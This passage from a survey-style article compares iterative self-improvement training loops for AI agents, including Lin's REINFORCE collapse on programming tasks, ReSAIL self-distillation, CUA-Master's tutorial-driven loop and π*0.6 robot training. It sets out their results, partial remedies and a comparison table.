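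Other loops of this kind have levelled off or kept improving. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching. They made most of their progress early, and the 7-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 0.372 to 0.360 after the second round. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies the idea to images, an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds. Average accuracy was still rising after five rounds, at 56.6%. *R-Zero* also looked successful after three rounds, so five rounds of gains do not rule out a later decline.

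### Rise and collapse on a fixed kind of task

Performance can collapse even when external checks, such as programming tests, determine the reward. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5 models with REINFORCE on competitive programming, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. In one run, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 updates, then fell almost to zero by update 200. The kind of task and the reward stayed the same, so the model did not lose an old skill by learning a new task. Lin attributes the collapse to the policy narrowing around brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards.

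That curve comes from a single run. The main experiment ran ten rounds of 20 updates each, usually with five runs per method, and each round started from the previous round's weights. With REINFORCE, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 34% on average at the peak of a round and 17% at the end. Its score was 25% before training and 11.8% after ten rounds. GRPO finished higher, at 20.7%, but its score fell about as much within a round on average.

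Part of the average drop may be noise, because a peak is the highest of up to 20 measurements. If each measurement were based on one attempt at each of 30 problems, and the true success rate stayed at 25%, the highest of 20 would exceed that rate by about 15 points on average. Noise cannot explain a fall from 81% to nearly zero. The size of the longer-term decline is also uncertain, since two evaluations of the 7-billion-parameter model after five rounds of REINFORCE gave 12.3% and 41.5%.

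Several remedies helped only in part:

- Stopping early: ending each round soon after the step at which the previous round had peaked, and continuing from the best version, raised the final score with REINFORCE to 22.2% in three runs. With GRPO it helped in two of three runs. The third reached 64.8% in round seven and fell to zero in round ten.
- Deciding between rounds: a controller that chose how to continue after each round raised the 3-billion-parameter model's final score from 4.9% to 9.5%, but made no clear difference at 7 billion. By the time it acted, the damage within the round had already happened.
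- A KL penalty: over three rounds of 50 updates, the unpenalised model ended at 6%, 75% and 22%, and the model with a penalty of 0.05 at 7%, 10% and 8%.

The last result differs from CANOPY's, where a KL penalty prevented a loss of entropy, but CANOPY's penalty was 500 times weaker and was always measured against the base model. According to Lin, recovery was poor because the penalty held the model close to the damaged version from the end of the previous round.

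Returning to a good version can also fail. In a short test, 20 more updates from the peak of the 200-update run gave a success rate of 81%, while the same training from a collapsed version gave zero. But when Lin always continued from the best version over three rounds, the final scores were 18.8% on C++ problems and only 0.4% on Python problems.

### A teacher that gets worse

Self-distillation gives the model a different source of guidance. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads a summary of a whole attempt, including how it ended. The student learns to make the same predictions without the summary, by minimising

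L = KL( π_S(·|h) ‖ π_T(·|h, c) )

averaged over the steps of the attempts. Here h is the history up to a step, c is the summary, and π_S and π_T are the student and teacher. In the next round, the trained student becomes the teacher.

In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran two such methods, SDPO and OEL, for three rounds of 30 updates. Each round continued from the latest weights and replaced the old attempts with fresh ones. The table shows success rates in per cent on unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which began at 57.0%.

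| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating successes | 60.4 | 61.2 | 63.8 |
| GRPO on stored attempts | 62.8 | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| SDPO | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| OEL | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

Plain self-distillation looked better than imitating successes after one round, but after three rounds it had fallen below the untrained model, while imitation was still slowly improving.

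ReSAIL makes two main changes. The student learns only from the 5% of steps at which the summary most changes the teacher's predictions, with the selected steps balanced across attempts. Training also keeps the student's predictions with the summary close to the teacher's, by adding the penalty

λ · KL( π_S(·|h, c) ‖ π_T(·|h, c) ), with λ = 0.5.

These changes raised the success rate after the third round by an average of 22.5 points across two base methods, two model sizes and three sets of test tasks.

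An ablation with OEL and the 4-billion-parameter model separates the two effects. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, selecting steps alone raised first-round success from 47.1% to 61.5%, but success fell to 37.8% by round three. Adding only the penalty barely helped at first, but success was 53.9% in round three. The full method reached 67.2%.

Jin and colleagues argue that the loop collapsed because each new teacher was worse at using the summaries. In a version with selection but no penalty, success with a fixed set of summaries fell from 61.5% after the first round to 44.8% after the third. Success without summaries was almost the same, at 60.4% and 45.6%, so by this measure there was little left to learn from the teacher. With the penalty, success with summaries rose from 58.9% to 70.3%.

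However, a penalty on the student's predictions without the summary worked nearly as well, with a final success rate of 65.9%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how far the policy moves in each round. The reported variation comes only from repeated tests of one trained model, so it does not show how much the curves would differ between training runs.

### New outside material in every round

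*CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that adds outside knowledge to what the agent already knows. The agent operates computers through the screen, the keyboard and typed commands. In each round, the system searches YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili for software tutorials, and a separate annotator model, normally a stronger one, extracts tasks and actions from them. The system breaks these tasks into reusable steps and combines the steps into new tasks, each with a program that checks the result. It then collects successful attempts in real software. The agent's failures determine which applications and skills the next search covers.

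The loop's three rounds added 63,000, 38,000 and 14,000 tasks. Each new version started from the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on all the data collected so far. A final stage of reinforcement learning used about 12,000 tasks. Performance rose in every round on all four benchmarks. On OSWorld Verified, a test of everyday computer tasks, the score rose from 54.6 for the base model to 80.2 at the end. As imitation approached a plateau on the easier tests, reinforcement learning added about 15 points on each of two harder ones.

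When each version of the agent annotated the data for the next, the scores still improved, but much less than with a stronger annotator. This supports the idea that outside information kept the loop improving. It does not show that the videos mattered most, because the annotator also added knowledge that the agent lacked. The data set also nearly doubled between the first and third rounds, so collecting the same amount at once might have produced some of the gain.

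### Physical robots

Evidence from physical robots covers even fewer rounds. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained π*0.6 (2025) on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections by people who took over when it went wrong. A learned value function estimated whether each action had improved the chance of success, and the policy learned to favour those that had. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour after this training. The company followed two tasks, folding laundry and assembling boxes, over two rounds, which can show an early gain but not whether it lasts.

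One reason for the short curves is that practice in the real world is laborious. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* that a program can reset a simulated environment, but restoring a real one takes physical work. Someone has to unfold the laundry before the robot can try again. SIMA 2 avoids this problem because it practises in games. Dong and colleagues also find that most of the systems they survey improve the agent, while few improve the process that produces the next improvement.

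### Comparing the designs

| Loop | Data in each round | Judge | Outside input | Rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Latest model's accepted answers | The model itself | Fixed questions | Gap closed in 2–3 | Plateau, with less variety |
| Wu and colleagues | Latest model's answers | Known answers | Fixed questions, solutions in round 1 | At least 5 | Reversal, then plateau |
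| *R-Zero* | New self-written questions | Majority vote | None | 5 | Early gain, then collapse |
| Lin, REINFORCE, 7 billion parameters | Fresh attempts | Program tests | Programming problems | 10 | Repeated rises and falls |
| OEL, 8 billion parameters | Fresh attempts replace old | Teacher with summary | Game feedback | 3 | Collapse |
| OEL with ReSAIL, 8 billion parameters | Fresh attempts replace old | Teacher with summary | Game feedback | 3 | Steady gain |
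| Yu and colleagues | All rounds, retrained from base | Checking programs and annotator | New videos, stronger annotator | 3, then reinforcement learning | Steady gain |
| π*0.6 | All rounds, retrained from base | Human labels and value function | Demonstrations and corrections | 2 | Gain |

The two loops that accumulated data and restarted from a base model both improved, but they also had the most outside help. The table cannot show whether the accumulated data, the restarts or the help caused the improvement. The loops also differ in their tasks, models and room to improve.

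The amount of training in a round also varies between systems. Lin's ten rounds total 200 updates and ReSAIL's three rounds total 90, while a single round of CUA-Master covers tens of thousands of tasks. Three rounds of steady gain in one system can therefore involve more training than ten unstable rounds in another.

The two OEL rows come closest to a controlled comparison, because they share the same model, tasks and number of updates. A similar test of outside material would be to run CUA-Master's loop twice with the same annotator and the same amount of data. One run would get new videos every round, and the other would build all its tasks from the first round's videos.
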